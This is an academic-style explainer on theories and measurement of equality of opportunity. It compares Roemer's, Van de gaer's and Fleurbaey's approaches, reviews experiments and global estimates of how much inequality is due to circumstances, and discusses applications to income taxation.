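Suppose there are two types of people, A and B. Half of each type make little effort and half make a lot. The government can choose between policies P and Q.

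| | Low effort | High effort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P, type A | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Policy P, type B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Policy Q, both types | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under P, the worst outcome is 2 at low effort and 6 at high effort, so Roemer's rule gives P a score of 4. It gives Q a score of 5 and therefore selects Q. Van de gaer's rule gives P a score of 6 and Q a score of 5, so it selects P.

Roemer's score for a policy is never higher than Van de gaer's, because the worst outcome at each rank is no higher than any given type's outcome at that rank. The two scores are equal if the same type does worst at every rank. So the rules can disagree only when the order of the types changes with effort under at least one policy, as it does under P.

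Trannoy pictures a policy as a grid, with a row for each type and a column for each level of effort. Someone who judges ex ante compares the rows and finds P fair, because both types average 6. Someone who judges ex post compares the types within each column and finds P unfair, because people of type A get 4 less than people of type B if they make little effort, and 4 more if they make a lot. Under Q, people who make the same effort get the same.

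A supporter of P could say that people of type A who end up with 2 could have had 10 if they had tried harder. This explains why they have less than the hard-working members of their own type, but not why they have less than people of type B who tried no harder than they did.

In *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity*, Fleurbaey and Peragine prove that a society cannot consistently use both tests. Their ex ante principle is deliberately weak. It applies only if one type has better circumstances than another and also gets larger transfers at every level of effort. In that case, making a member of the better-placed type worse off and a member of the other type better off counts as an improvement. Their ex post principle applies to two people who make the same effort but have different circumstances. Lowering the higher outcome and raising the lower one counts as an improvement, provided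 their ranking doesn't reverse.

We can illustrate their proof with numbers using the lessons formula, in which a person's outcome is grant times effort, plus family background. Olga, Pia, Rafi and Sven each belong to a different type. At first, everyone within a type gets the same grant. The government then changes only these four people's grants.

| Person | Background | Effort | Grant before → after | Outcome before → after |
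|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | 3 | 3 | 30 → 31 | 93 → 96 |
| Pia | 6 | 1 | 33 → 32 | 39 → 38 |
| Rafi | 33 | 1 | 15 → 16 | 48 → 49 |
| Sven | 36 | 3 | 18 → 17 | 90 → 87 |

Pia's type has a better background than Olga's and gets larger grants at both levels of effort, even after the change. Moving 1 from Pia to Olga is therefore an improvement ex ante, and so is moving 1 from Sven to Rafi. But the ex post view compares people who make the same effort. Olga was already ahead of Sven, and Rafi was already ahead of Pia. The change widens each gap by 2, so it is worse ex post.

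The example works because which of two people does better can depend on how much effort they both make. Olga does better than Sven when both make a lot of effort, but she would do worse if both made little. According to Fleurbaey and Peragine, the conflict remains even if both principles apply only when one person's outcome rises by exactly as much as the other's falls.

They also show that ex post compensation conflicts with a very weak principle of reward. Suppose two people have the same circumstances but one gets a larger transfer. The principle requires only that some small sacrifice by that person be worthwhile if the other gains enough. Liberal and utilitarian reward both imply this principle, and both are compatible with ex ante compensation. The conflict between compensation and neutrality is therefore part of a wider conflict between judging results and judging prospects.

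Fleurbaey and Peragine would prioritize ex post compensation. They suspect that the ex ante version misleads people because it looks like another way to express the same ideal. Their main reason is that writers on equal opportunity generally think opportunities are equal only when people who make the same effort succeed equally. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks equal prospects are what matter. Van de gaer's rule is also easier to apply, because a government can compare average outcomes without deciding who tried equally hard.

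Roemer and Fleurbaey both take the ex post approach, but they disagree about what counts as equal effort and how much more people should get for greater effort.

### Effort that comes from upbringing

Roemer holds people responsible for what they control, while Fleurbaey, according to Trannoy, holds them responsible for their preferences, wherever these come from. If Carl studies little because he does not care about school, Roemer asks how much of his indifference is typical of his type. Fleurbaey can accept Carl's preference unless it shows that Carl lacked autonomy.

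Roemer and Brian Barry disagreed about Roemer's example of Asian children who work hard at school because their parents press them to. Roemer regarded the pressure as a circumstance outside the children's control, and wanted to reward the effort that would remain "if we could somehow disembody individuals from their circumstances". Barry replied that hard work is just as admirable, and deserves just as much reward, when it comes from family pressure.

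Many people might agree with Roemer about Carl and with Barry about these children, but they can't consistently do both if they use Roemer's ranks. Carl gets credit for being in the middle of a type that studies little, so someone in the middle of a type that studies a lot can get no more credit than he does. Barry's position is also consistent, but it leaves Carl responsible for the 10 marks he loses by studying five hours less than the middle pupil in Ana's type.

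Trannoy thinks it makes more sense to remove the influence of background from effort if responsibility depends on control. Someone may know that they love the countryside because they grew up there, and still want others to respect that preference. But someone who is less able to read music because of their origins could reasonably ask for compensation. The difference seems to be that the first person is happy with what their upbringing gave them, while the second feels that they lack something. This is close to Dworkin's test, which excuses people only for cravings they wish they did not have. Carl is a hard case for this test because he doesn't feel that he lacks anything.

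Roemer distinguishes four ways parents affect their children's opportunities, through social connections, through beliefs and skills, through genes, and through preferences and aspirations. He regards the first three as circumstances that call for compensation. Trannoy calls the fourth more debatable, because passing on aspirations takes effort from the parents but is a circumstance for the children. The philosopher Adam Swift argues that families pass on many advantages through intimate activities that deserve protection, and that preventing these activities would violate the family's autonomy in a way that preventing a bequest would not.

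Swift's argument restricts what a government may do to Ana's parents, but it does not show that Carl's disadvantage is fair. A school could spend more on getting Carl interested in his lessons without interfering in anyone's home life. But Ana's parents might ask why they should pay to offset something they were right to do.

Hild and Voorhoeve object to the ranks themselves. They imagine a society in which a person's risk of a serious illness depends only on government policy and how much that person smokes. A third of the population care little about their health and smoke 10 to 20 cigarettes a day. Another third care about their health and smoke no more than 5. The last third also care, but smoke 5 to 15 because cigarette advertising has misled them about the danger.

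Roemer's method puts people who saw the advertising in one type and everyone else in another. The heaviest smokers in the first type smoke 15 cigarettes a day, and the heaviest in the second smoke 20. Because they have the same rank within their types, the method treats them as having tried equally hard to stay healthy. At this rank, the people who saw the advertising face the lower risk, so being misled appears to be an advantage. Among the lightest smokers, those who saw the advertising smoke 5 cigarettes a day and those who did not smoke none, which is the expected pattern.

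The problem arises because all the careless people are in the second type. Hild and Voorhoeve argue that equal opportunity allows types to have different results if their members differ in something they are responsible for. They credit Fleurbaey with pointing out that ranks correctly identify the effect of circumstances only under very special conditions. Roemer could reply that such patterns are rarely coincidences, and that whatever made so many people in one type careless should count as a circumstance. This is a reasonable answer for broad social groups, whose habits usually have social causes, but the objection succeeds if the pattern really is a coincidence.

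The objection also applies to income. Hild and Voorhoeve cite research finding that innate ability is correlated with parents' education but not caused by it. If so, a government that equalised incomes between children of more and less educated parents would partly be compensating for ability. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether ability counts as a circumstance. Someone who, like Rawls, sees natural gifts as the result of a lottery would want to compensate for ability anyway.

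### The 2012 exchange about reward

In 2012, Roemer and Fleurbaey debated their theories in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*. Roemer doubted that anyone had a satisfactory theory of how much reward effort deserves. But his own rule must reward effort somehow, and it does so in a broadly utilitarian way because it averages over ranks.

This can weaken compensation as well. Policy B removed the whole effect of family background and led to outcomes of 3 and 27, so Roemer's rule gives it a score of 15, the average of the two. If the government instead gave all the grants to people who make a lot of effort, they would all reach 30, and the worst outcome among those who make little effort would be 1. This policy scores 15.5, so Roemer's rule selects it even though background still matters among people who make little effort. Egalitarian equivalence would not allow this, because it fully satisfies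 compensation.

Roemer was willing to add an aversion to inequality to his criterion, so that gains at the lower ranks count for more than equal gains at the higher ranks. A policy S, added to the choice between P and Q, would give people of both types 3 for low effort and 8 for high effort. On Roemer's original rule, S scores 5.5 and ranks above Q, which scores 5. If society averages the logarithms of the worst outcomes instead, S is as good as giving everyone about 4.9, so Q ranks higher. A society that cared only about the lowest rank would score S at 3 and prefer Q by a wide margin.

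Adding aversion to inequality makes Roemer's rule more flexible but also brings it closer to equalising outcomes. Suppose everyone in a society has the same circumstances, so there is only one type and nobody needs compensation. Roemer's original rule then amounts to utilitarian reward. With a strong aversion to inequality, the rule would take money from people who work hard and give it to people who do not, even though they already had equal opportunity.

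Fleurbaey defended neutrality, which in this society would mean giving everyone the same transfer. If two people's incomes differ only because one prefers more free time, a government that moves money between them favours one preference over the other, whether it wants to raise a total or narrow a gap.

Roemer's rule can rank P, Q and S from the outcomes alone, but to tell whether S is neutral, Fleurbaey would also need to know the transfers behind it. The gap between 3 and 8 might come entirely from people's own work or partly from a subsidy.

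Hild and Voorhoeve would separate the two questions. They think equal opportunity rules out differences due to morally irrelevant factors but does not restrict other differences. Q and S both satisfy it, and a society needs a further principle, such as desert, to choose between them. Their principle of *opportunity dominance* gives priority to whoever is worst off among people with the same relevant characteristics. It favours S over P, because the worst-off do better under S at both levels of effort. It does not decide between P and Q, because Q is better for the worst-off at low effort and P is better for the worst-off at high effort. The principle avoids a controversial theory of reward, but a government would often need one anyway to make a decision.

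Trannoy (2017), in *Les théories de l’égalité des opportunités de Fleurbaey et de Roemer*, tried to combine the two approaches by proposing a principle of "reward on average", which is compatible with ex post compensation in a quite general setting. In the wage example, the policy that pays everyone 2 for one hour and 6 for three suggests how such a principle could work. Everyone gains 4 from the two extra hours, which is the average of the 2 that low-wage workers and the 6 that high-wage workers would gain without the policy.

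Trannoy also shows how Fleurbaey's approach can take account of social influences on private choices. A society could then hold people responsible for their preferences, as Fleurbaey does, while making some allowance for where those preferences came from. Trannoy's work suggests that the two theories are closer than Roemer and Fleurbaey's exchange implies, although a society that combined them would still have to decide how much allowance to make for someone like Carl.

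### What people reward in experiments

Economists have tested whether people make allowances for effort that circumstances have shaped. Andre (2025), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, reports an experiment in which 653 American adults, called spectators, divided money between the two workers in pairs of online workers. The workers looked up email addresses and could complete as many tasks as they liked. A lottery set their pay at 50 cents or 10 cents a task, and each pair had one worker on each rate.

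For half of the spectators, the workers learned their rate only after they had finished, so both members of a pair had chosen their effort under the same conditions. For the other half, the workers knew their rate from the start, and they completed an average of 16.8 tasks at 50 cents but only 5.0 at 10 cents. The spectators knew about the lottery and when the workers had learned its result.

Each spectator judged the same seven hypothetical divisions of work, such as 35 tasks by the better-paid worker and 15 by the other. The spectators also judged one real pair of workers, without knowing which pair was real, and Andre carried out the decisions of 100 spectators chosen at random. A spectator who thought like Roemer would have given the low-paid worker more when the low rate had discouraged him from working.

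On average, the spectators made no such allowance. They gave the low-paid worker 43.6 per cent of the money when the workers had known their rates, and 44.1 per cent when they had not. Both are well above the 31.9 per cent he would have received without redistribution, so the spectators did correct for the unequal rates, but not for the effect of those rates on effort. The 95 per cent confidence interval excludes an allowance of more than 0.8 percentage points. When Andre pooled this experiment with two others, covering 2,409 people, the estimated allowance was 0.0 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 0.7.

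The spectators understood that pay affects effort. They guessed that workers would complete 3.46 times as many tasks at the higher rate; the true figure was 3.33. Andre told another group about the effect just before they divided the money, and showed them workers' comments explaining it. This group gave the low-paid worker 43.5 per cent.

Knowing what a particular worker would have done did make a difference. In another experiment, with 945 spectators, Andre had workers commit in advance to a number of tasks at each pay rate. Some spectators then learned that the low-paid worker would have done as much as his partner if paid 50 cents a task. They gave him 9.7 percentage points more than spectators who learned that he would not have worked harder.

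Even with this information, the spectators disagreed. Andre estimates that 40 per cent of them reward the effort a worker actually made, which agrees with Barry. Another 28 per cent reward the effort he would have made under equal conditions, which is closer to Roemer. One spectator in this second group explained that the low-paid worker had contributed less only because of the random assignment. Of the rest, 16 per cent accept any inequality and 15 per cent always want equal pay.

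Andre found a similar pattern in stories about real life. In one of them, a black employee does not work hard for a promotion that his employer's racism would have denied him anyway. In the other, a person who grew up in poverty with few opportunities makes hardly any effort. In the discrimination story, 81 per cent of respondents thought the circumstances were unfair, but 96 per cent thought the unequal outcome was fair. In the poverty story, 73 per cent thought the circumstances were unfair and 82 per cent thought the outcome was fair.

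Uncertainty also matters in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022), which compares luck that works through unequal opportunities with luck that affects results more directly. When luck worked through unequal opportunities and impartial third parties were unsure how much it had mattered, they tolerated more inequality, and more of them chose not to redistribute anything. Information about how likely a result was to reflect merit changed their decisions a great deal.

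These experiments fit Barry's view of effort better than Roemer's, but they do not support Fleurbaey's either. Andre's lottery changed what workers could earn but not their preferences. Fleurbaey also treats a wage rate set by lottery as a circumstance, so he would want two workers with the same preferences to end up equally well off, counting both free time and pay. The main experiment therefore does not test the dispute about preferences that come from upbringing. The story about poverty comes closer to testing it, but it mixes a lack of opportunity with whatever growing up poor does to a person's ambitions.

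The experiments cannot show who is right, because most people could be mistaken about what is fair. Andre says that he is studying people's judgements, and that there are good arguments for both ways of rewarding effort. His findings could still matter to Roemer, who lets each society decide what counts as a circumstance. If most Americans hold people responsible for choices that circumstances shaped, Roemer has to explain why his ranks should override their view.

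He could answer that their view depends on the setting. Trannoy describes a study of 400 people in Marseille, most of whom agreed with Dworkin that people should be compensated for circumstances and brute luck but not for effort or option luck. When a questionnaire asked separately about a salesman and school pupils, most respondents held the salesman responsible for his effort, his talent and the gambles he took. For the pupils, only effort counted, and respondents were split even on that. A society could therefore use Roemer's ranks for schools and still reward adults for the work they actually do.

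Andre's results suggest a practical difficulty even for people who share Roemer's principle. Because a rank is a statistical estimate, it can show that pupils from homes like Carl's tend to study less, but not that Carl himself would have studied eight hours a week in a home like Ana's. Andre's spectators made allowances when they knew what a particular worker would have done, but not when they knew only the average effect. A school that gave Carl extra credit because of his rank would probably have trouble convincing them.

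## How much of actual inequality counts as unfair?

Economists have turned these principles into measures of unfair inequality. Suppose four people each have an income equal to their score for family background multiplied by their score for effort. Each score is either 1 or 3, and everyone has a different combination, so the incomes are 1, 3, 3 and 9.

One common measure of inequality is the *mean log deviation*. If n people have incomes x(i) and an average income of μ, it equals

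(1/n) Σ ln(μ/x(i)).

The mean log deviation is zero when everyone has the same income, and it stays the same if all incomes double. The four people have an average income of 4 and a mean log deviation of 0.288.

To find out how much of this inequality comes from background, we can replace each person's income with the average for their background, which is 2 for the poor and 6 for the rich. Incomes of 2, 2, 6 and 6 have a mean log deviation of 0.144, which is half of the total, so the other half is inequality among people with the same background. This *between-group* measure is ex ante because it compares average prospects. Like utilitarian reward, it gives no weight to how incomes vary among people with the same circumstances.

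The share of inequality due to background depends on how inequality is measured. The *Gini coefficient* is half the average gap between two people's incomes, divided by average income. It is 0.375 for the four people and 0.25 for the group averages, so by this measure background accounts for two thirds of the inequality. The mean log deviation gives less weight to small gaps. Halving every gap halves the Gini, but reduces the mean log deviation to roughly a quarter of its value.

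### Direct unfairness and the fairness gap

In *Unfair inequalities in health and health care* (2009), Fleurbaey and Schokkaert proposed two other measures. *Direct unfairness* is the inequality that would remain if everyone had the same responsibility characteristics. The *fairness gap* is the difference between what people have and what they would have if circumstances had no effect. The table applies both measures to the four people, with a reference effort of 2 and a reference background of 3.

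| Person | Income | Income at effort 2 | Income with background 3 | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, low effort | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Poor, high effort | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Rich, low effort | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Rich, high effort | 9 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

Direct unfairness compares people's incomes at a reference effort. Here those incomes are 2 and 6, so both poor people are 4 behind. By the fairness gap, the hard-working poor person loses three times as much as the other poor person. Direct unfairness corresponds to conditional equality, which also uses a reference effort, and the fairness gap corresponds to egalitarian equivalence, which uses a reference background.

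Each measure has the same weakness as the rule it is based on. Direct unfairness can be zero at the reference effort even though background still matters at other levels of effort, as it did in the lessons example. The fairness gap avoids this problem but depends on how hard a person works. If the first poor person in the table worked harder, her gap would grow from 2 to 6 even though her background was the same. That is reasonable if we want to know how much worse off her background makes her, but it means that a society can become less fair by this measure because poor people work more.

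### When background affects effort

So far, poor and rich people have been equally likely to make a lot of effort. Suppose instead that there are four people from each background, and one of the poor and three of the rich make a lot of effort. The poor then have incomes of 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the rich have 3, 9, 9 and 9. The total mean log deviation is 0.405.

The between-group measure compares group averages of 1.5 and 7.5, and attributes 72 per cent of the inequality to background. It fits Roemer's view, which counts the effect of background on effort as unfair. Barry would hold people responsible for their effort wherever it came from. Direct unfairness fits his view better because it compares everyone at the same level of effort. It amounts to only 35 per cent of total inequality.

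According to a summary quoted in *How Useful is Inequality of Opportunity as a Policy Construct?* (Kanbur and Wagstaff, 2014), Adam Swift holds that circumstances should include only influences that have no effect on children's efforts. One way to apply this is to credit effort with everything associated with it, which leaves 28 per cent of the inequality as unfair. So the three philosophers could agree on every fact about these eight people and still judge 72, 35 and 28 per cent of the inequality unfair.

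The same choice arises in health research. *A three-stage approach to measuring health inequalities and inequities* classes health differences due to smoking, body mass index and exercise as legitimate under a definition based on equal opportunity, but as illegitimate under one based on whether policy could change them.

Most international estimates follow Roemer in using between-group measures, partly because household surveys often record parents' education and jobs but rarely record how hard people try.

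### From surveys to estimates

With real data, a researcher predicts each person's income from their circumstances and then measures the inequality of the predictions. The simplest way to make the predictions is to sort people into groups with identical circumstances and use each group's average income. But ten circumstances with three categories each would produce 59,049 groups, far more than most surveys could fill.

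In 2011, the economists Francisco Ferreira and Jérémie Gignoux studied Latin America with a method that needs much less data. They used a regression, a formula fitted to the data, in which each circumstance raises or lowers income by a fixed percentage. The method is easy to use, but its basic form assumes that circumstances do not interact. For example, it assumes that having a graduate mother changes income by the same percentage for sons and daughters.

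Estimates of unfair inequality will be too low if the survey leaves out relevant circumstances. If "effort" in the four-person example were really childhood health, all of the inequality would be unfair, but a researcher who knew only family background would still report that half of it was.

Estimates can also be too high because of *overfitting*, or mistaking chance for a real pattern. Suppose circumstances had no effect on income, and a researcher divided 6,000 people into 600 groups of ten. The group averages would still differ by chance, and about a tenth of the variance in income would appear to come from circumstances. With only one person in each group, all of the variance would appear to come from circumstances.

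Brunori, Hufe and Mahler (2023), in *The roots of inequality*, used machine learning to reduce both errors. Their program builds a *regression tree* in these steps:

1. It tests whether income is related to each recorded circumstance.
2. It picks the circumstance with the strongest evidence of a link, and stops if the evidence is too weak.
3. It divides people into two groups at the point where that circumstance makes the clearest difference.
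4. It repeats the process within each group.

The final groups serve as types. A small change in the sample can change a single tree a lot, so Brunori and colleagues also averaged 200 trees into a *forest*. They built each tree from about 60 per cent of the sample, drawn at random, and considered only some of the circumstances at each division. No method of this kind can make up for circumstances that the survey did not record.

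They applied these methods to a 2011 survey of 31 European countries, using the household incomes of people aged 30 to 60. The circumstances included sex, country of birth, parents' education and occupations, the make-up of the childhood household and whether it owned its home. To test each method, they fitted it to two thirds of a country's sample and predicted the incomes of the other third. Compared with forests, the average squared error was 7.8 per cent higher for a standard regression and 2.2 per cent higher for single trees.

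The choice of method also changed the ranking of countries. The regression gave higher estimates of unequal opportunity than the forests in 21 of the 31 countries. Sweden and the Netherlands were among the countries with the most equal opportunities in the forest estimates, but at about the same level as Germany and France in the regression estimates. Brunori and colleagues also compared three earlier studies that had used the same survey. The country rankings in two of them were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of the disagreement may be because one study used individual instead of household income.

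Better predictions do not guarantee a better estimate of unfair inequality. Brunori and colleagues acknowledge that a method that overfits could come closer to the truth by accident, because its error would partly cancel the error from missing circumstances. But nobody could tell when this had happened, so this possibility is not a good reason to prefer such a method.

### Estimates for 72 countries

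Ferreira, Peragine and colleagues (2026), in *Global Estimates of Opportunity and Mobility*, applied trees and forests to 196 surveys from 72 countries with two thirds of the world's population. Each survey had to record at least five of seven circumstances: place of birth, sex, ethnicity, and each parent's education and occupation. The researchers measured household income, or consumption where they lacked suitable income data, and adjusted it for household size and age.

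By the Gini coefficient, circumstances predict an average of 40.9 per cent of inequality. The table gives the latest forest estimates for seven countries.

| Country and year | Total inequality (Gini) | Share due to circumstances (Gini) | Share due to circumstances (mean log deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2017 | 0.610 | 76.7% | 52.1% |
| Brazil, 2014 | 0.488 | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| Colombia, 2010 | 0.535 | 48.0% | 19.4% |
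| China, 2018 | 0.497 | 44.1% | 16.6% |
| United States, 2014 | 0.395 | 41.6% | 15.2% |
| United Kingdom, 2011 | 0.324 | 29.5% | 7.9% |
| Denmark, 2019 | 0.268 | 26.9% | 5.6% |

The American share is 41.6 per cent in one column and 15.2 per cent in the other, for the same people and circumstances. A politician could accurately quote either figure to make the problem look large or small. The seven countries are in the same order in both columns, so comparisons between countries seem safer than any single percentage.

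Even comparisons of these shares can mislead, because a share can rise when nothing has become less fair. In the four-person example, if a government halved the income gaps among people with the same background, the poor would have 1.5 and 2.5 and the rich would have 4.5 and 7.5. The averages would still be 2 and 6, but the share due to background, measured by the mean log deviation, would rise from 50 to 82 per cent. Denmark's 26.9 per cent is a share of a small total, and the Gini of its predicted incomes is only 0.07, compared with 0.16 in the United States and 0.47 in South Africa.

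The method still matters a great deal in some countries. In Uzbekistan, a single tree attributes 20.8 per cent of the Gini to circumstances, while a forest attributes 39.5 per cent. Either the tree missed real differences or the forest picked up chance ones. Ferreira and colleagues prefer forests because averaging many trees makes the estimates less dependent on the particular sample.

They also calculated ex post estimates, which follow Roemer in comparing people at the same rank within their types. With single trees, China's share is 39.0 per cent ex ante and 58.8 per cent ex post, while Denmark's is about 21 per cent either way. Across all the surveys the two estimates are strongly correlated, so the conflict between the principles often matters less in practice than in theory.

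Household income figures also miss inequality within households. A husband and wife count as equally well off even if he controls all the money, so sex appears to matter less than it does. Anne Phillips wanted men and women to be equally represented at every level of pay, and checking that would require figures for individuals.

In countries with more unequal incomes, circumstances tend to account for a larger share of the inequality. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that income gaps between families become gaps in their children's opportunities, which then produce new income gaps. This fits the argument that unequal outcomes for parents undermine equal opportunity for children, although a correlation between countries cannot prove it. Muñoz Saavedra and Van der Weide (2025) similarly found that, across 87 countries, children's incomes depend more on their parents' incomes where inequality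 is higher. Such studies of mobility in effect treat parents' income as the only circumstance, so they usually capture less of the unfairness.

### Should governments use these figures?

Ravi Kanbur and Adam Wagstaff, an economist at the World Bank, doubt that governments should rely on such estimates. They mainly criticize a 2009 World Bank study of seven Latin American countries by Ricardo Paes de Barros and colleagues. The study measured income inequality by the mean log deviation and attributed a share of it to six circumstances, ranging from a quarter in Colombia to half in Guatemala.

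De Barros and his colleagues described these figures as lower bounds, because they had not observed every circumstance. Kanbur and Wagstaff reply that policymakers will treat a lower bound as the actual figure, whatever the caveats. If the estimate is 25 per cent, the truth could be 75 per cent, but a minister might conclude that "we are doing quite well on the equity front". Ordinary inequality statistics also contain errors, but they are not defined in a way that makes them too low by an unknown amount. Two countries with the same true share could have different estimates just because one asks more questions in its surveys.

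Defenders can answer that a lower bound is still useful when it is high. If circumstances predict three quarters of South Africa's inequality, adding more circumstances is unlikely to show that opportunities there are equal. A high estimate can therefore give a government reason to act, but only if the researchers have avoided overfitting. A low estimate is much less informative because unmeasured circumstances could explain more of the inequality, so a government can't treat it as a reason to relax.

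The newer studies partly address the complaint about comparisons. Ferreira and colleagues use a similar list of circumstances everywhere and apply the same statistical tests, which they think greatly reduces the problem. But the categories still differ. Brazil's survey records which of 26 states a person was born in, or whether they were born abroad. Belgium's records only whether a person was born in Belgium, elsewhere in the EU, or outside the EU, so no algorithm can use it to find gaps between Belgian regions.

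Kanbur and Wagstaff also object to treating all inequality that circumstances do not predict as fair. De Barros and his colleagues explicitly accepted inequality due to luck and talent, but a child who falls ill from a parent's cigarette smoke has had bad luck without taking any risk, and nobody chooses their innate talent. Brunori and colleagues avoid this mistake by saying that the unexplained part contains unfair inequality as well as the effects of effort. They are right to be cautious, but the percentage is harder to use when nobody knows how much of the unexplained part is acceptable.

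The problem is clearest for children. The 2009 study also introduced a Human Opportunity Index, which starts with the proportion of children who have some basic service and reduces it if access varies with circumstances. Suppose 80 per cent of children have clean water, and this share is the same across regions and family backgrounds. The index makes no deduction for inequality, although the other fifth of children are not responsible for lacking clean water. Kanbur and Wagstaff point out that, by the study's own principles, all of this inequality is unfair. Researchers could fix this inconsistency by counting all inequality among young children, which would amount to measuring equality of outcomes.

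Kanbur and Wagstaff think outcomes should take priority among adults too when deprivation is extreme. They imagine a soup kitchen server who, before handing over a bowl, asks each person whether circumstances or lack of effort brought them there. Defenders of equal opportunity can accept this priority by first guaranteeing a minimum, as some World Bank economists have proposed, and then measuring unfair inequality above it.

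Roemer and Trannoy's more general reason to keep trying is that economists who ignore the difference between acceptable and unacceptable inequality may be measuring something of no ethical importance. Two countries with the same Gini could differ greatly in how much family background matters. Kanbur and Wagstaff can accept this and still prefer narrower research, such as studies of what causes particular inequalities in health, because governments can act more directly on the results. They also welcome the research on what determines people's incomes, and admit that describing it as research on "equality of opportunity" may interest policymakers who would ignore a report on "equality".

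The World Bank blog post *Inequality of opportunity* calls the idea "rather dangerous" but suggests it might be useful if "turned upside down". One way to do this would be to measure the inequality due to effort and presume the rest is unfair. Suppose income equals background times effort times luck, where each factor is either 1 or 3 and every combination is equally common. Measured by the mean log deviation, each factor accounts for a third of the inequality. A researcher who observed only background would report that at least a third of the inequality was unfair, while one who observed only effort would report that at most two thirds was. The two figures differ by the share due to luck, and more data would not settle whether people should bear the effects of luck.

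## How have tax, health and admissions systems used these principles?

Tax offices, health funds and universities have to decide what each person gets, whereas a researcher measuring unfair inequality can leave part of it unexplained. Health funds have come closest to applying Fleurbaey's theory, mostly without intending to. The theory has mainly produced proposals in taxation, and universities have found their own ways to allow for applicants' backgrounds.

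### Income tax

Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018), in *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*, study people who differ in their wage rates, which count as circumstances, and in their taste for work, for which society holds them responsible. If the government knew both, it could give each person a lump sum that stayed the same however much they worked. In practice it sees only earnings. Someone who earns £20,000 a year could be a full-time cleaner or a lawyer who works one day a week. People can misreport their hours, and if they could get money by saying they find work unbearable, nobody could check whether they were telling the truth.

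Fleurbaey and Maniquet compare people using a form of egalitarian equivalence based on a reference wage. A person's score is the lump sum that would leave them as well off as they are now if they could also work as much as they liked at that wage. If the reference wage is zero, they would gain no income by working, so the score is the income that would leave them as well off as they are now without working.

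Suppose Tara and Umar could each earn £20,000 a year by working full time at the minimum wage. Tara does so and takes home £18,000 after tax. She doesn't mind work much, and £4,000 makes up for a full year of it. Umar would need £25,000 to make up for a full year, so he stays at home on a benefit of £10,000. (For part-time work, both figures shrink in proportion.)

| Reference wage, full time | Tara's score | Umar's score |
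|---|---|---|
| £0 | £14,000 | £10,000 |
| £8,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| £20,000 | −£2,000 | £10,000 |

Tara's and Umar's lives are the same in each row of the table, but which of them is worse off depends on the reference wage. With a reference of zero, Umar is worse off, because Tara would accept £14,000 to stop working. With a reference of £20,000, Tara is worse off. Work at that wage would be worth £16,000 to her after allowing for the effort, so she could pay £2,000 first and be as well off as she is now.

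If society gives absolute priority to whoever has the lowest score, a reference of zero means making the lowest income as high as possible. This favours a generous income for people without work, which a government could provide as a basic income paid to everyone without conditions. The government could also withdraw the money steeply as people earn more, if that funded a higher minimum.

With the minimum wage as the reference, everyone who earns up to £20,000 should get the same grant and pay no tax on additional earnings within that range. If the grant varies with earnings, as it does for Tara and Umar, the person who gets the least from the government has the lowest score, so paying other low earners more does nothing for the worst-off. The government could instead cut everyone in the range to the lowest amount and share the savings equally among them. It now pays Umar £10,000 and collects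 £2,000 from Tara, so for the same net cost of £8,000 it could give each of them £4,000. This grant is as unconditional as a basic income, but it is less than half of Umar's present benefit.

Above the minimum wage, the only purpose of the tax is then to raise as much money as possible for the grant. If people's earnings don't respond to lump sums, the marginal tax rate T′ at earnings *y* satisfies

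T′(y) / (1 − T′(y)) = (1 − F(y)) / (ε(y) · y · f(y)).

Here 1 − F(y) is the share of people who earn more than *y*, and f(y) measures how many earn about *y*. The elasticity ε(y) is the percentage by which earnings rise when people keep 1 per cent more of each extra pound. If a fifth of people earn more than *y*, the elasticity is 0.25 and y · f(y) is 0.4, then the right-hand side is 2, which gives a marginal rate of 67 per cent. The rate is high when many people earn more than *y*, and low when people near *y* would respond by working much less.

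A reference wage above the minimum wage would favour Tara even more. *Fair Income Tax* (2006) uses a related criterion: the lower a tax's highest average rate on low incomes, the better the tax. The largest subsidies should then go to people with the lowest skills who work the longest hours.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet give reasons for choosing a low reference. Umar may dislike work because the only jobs open to him are unpleasant or dangerous, or because he has a sick relative to look after, and the model would wrongly count this as a taste. A reference above the minimum wage could also leave someone like him worse off than if he had neither work nor income. These are good reasons not to go above the minimum wage, but they don't show whether the reference should be the minimum wage or zero.

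### What existing taxes imply

The same method can show which reference wage would justify an existing policy. The American welfare reform of 1996 tied cash assistance more closely to work. Fleurbaey and Maniquet report that the reform counts as an improvement only if the reference wage is high enough, and choosing a high reference wage favours people who work hard.

They also examined the 2013 American income tax for a couple with two children, taking $25,000 as the household's full-time minimum wage. When the reference was set at 76 per cent of the minimum wage, couples with no earnings and couples earning $25,000 were equally badly off. A lower reference would give priority to those with no earnings, and a higher one to the working poor.

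Someone who cares more about neutrality between people with the same wage would judge the tax differently. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed that people share what they can earn in a fixed part of their working time and keep the rest. If that part is 40 per cent of full time, the worst-off Americans in 2013 by this measure were those with the highest incomes, because their marginal tax rate was slightly above 40 per cent. Once the shared part exceeds about 44 per cent, priority returns to people with lower incomes. The measure can count someone on $650,000 as badly off because it compares what people keep with what their own wage would bring them, and so lets them profit from much of their talent.

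De Frahan and Maniquet, in *Preference responsibility versus poverty reduction*, combine the principle that people are responsible for their preferences with the aim of reducing poverty. Their optimal tax has zero or negative marginal rates on low incomes, and its shape resembles the actual American schedule for households with at least one child. Congress may not have had these principles in mind, since a wish to encourage work could lead to a similar schedule.

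Roemer's rule can lead to far higher taxes. Fleurbaey and Maniquet describe a study in which Roemer and colleagues measured outcomes by the logarithm of income and gave no weight to leisure. The recommended tax rates were above 80 per cent for some European countries. Taxes this high could make everyone worse off by their own standards, because the loss of free time to people who value it was not counted in the study.

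### Paying people who choose not to work

Rawls thought a surfer in Malibu who chose not to work had no claim to public support, because so much leisure meant he was not among the worst-off. Van Parijs replied that the state should not take a view on how to live, and that a basic income would let anyone have as much leisure as they wished. *Basic income versus fairness* (Germain, 2024) tries to settle the dispute with a model in which people who stay out of the labour market also produce things at home, such as meals and childcare.

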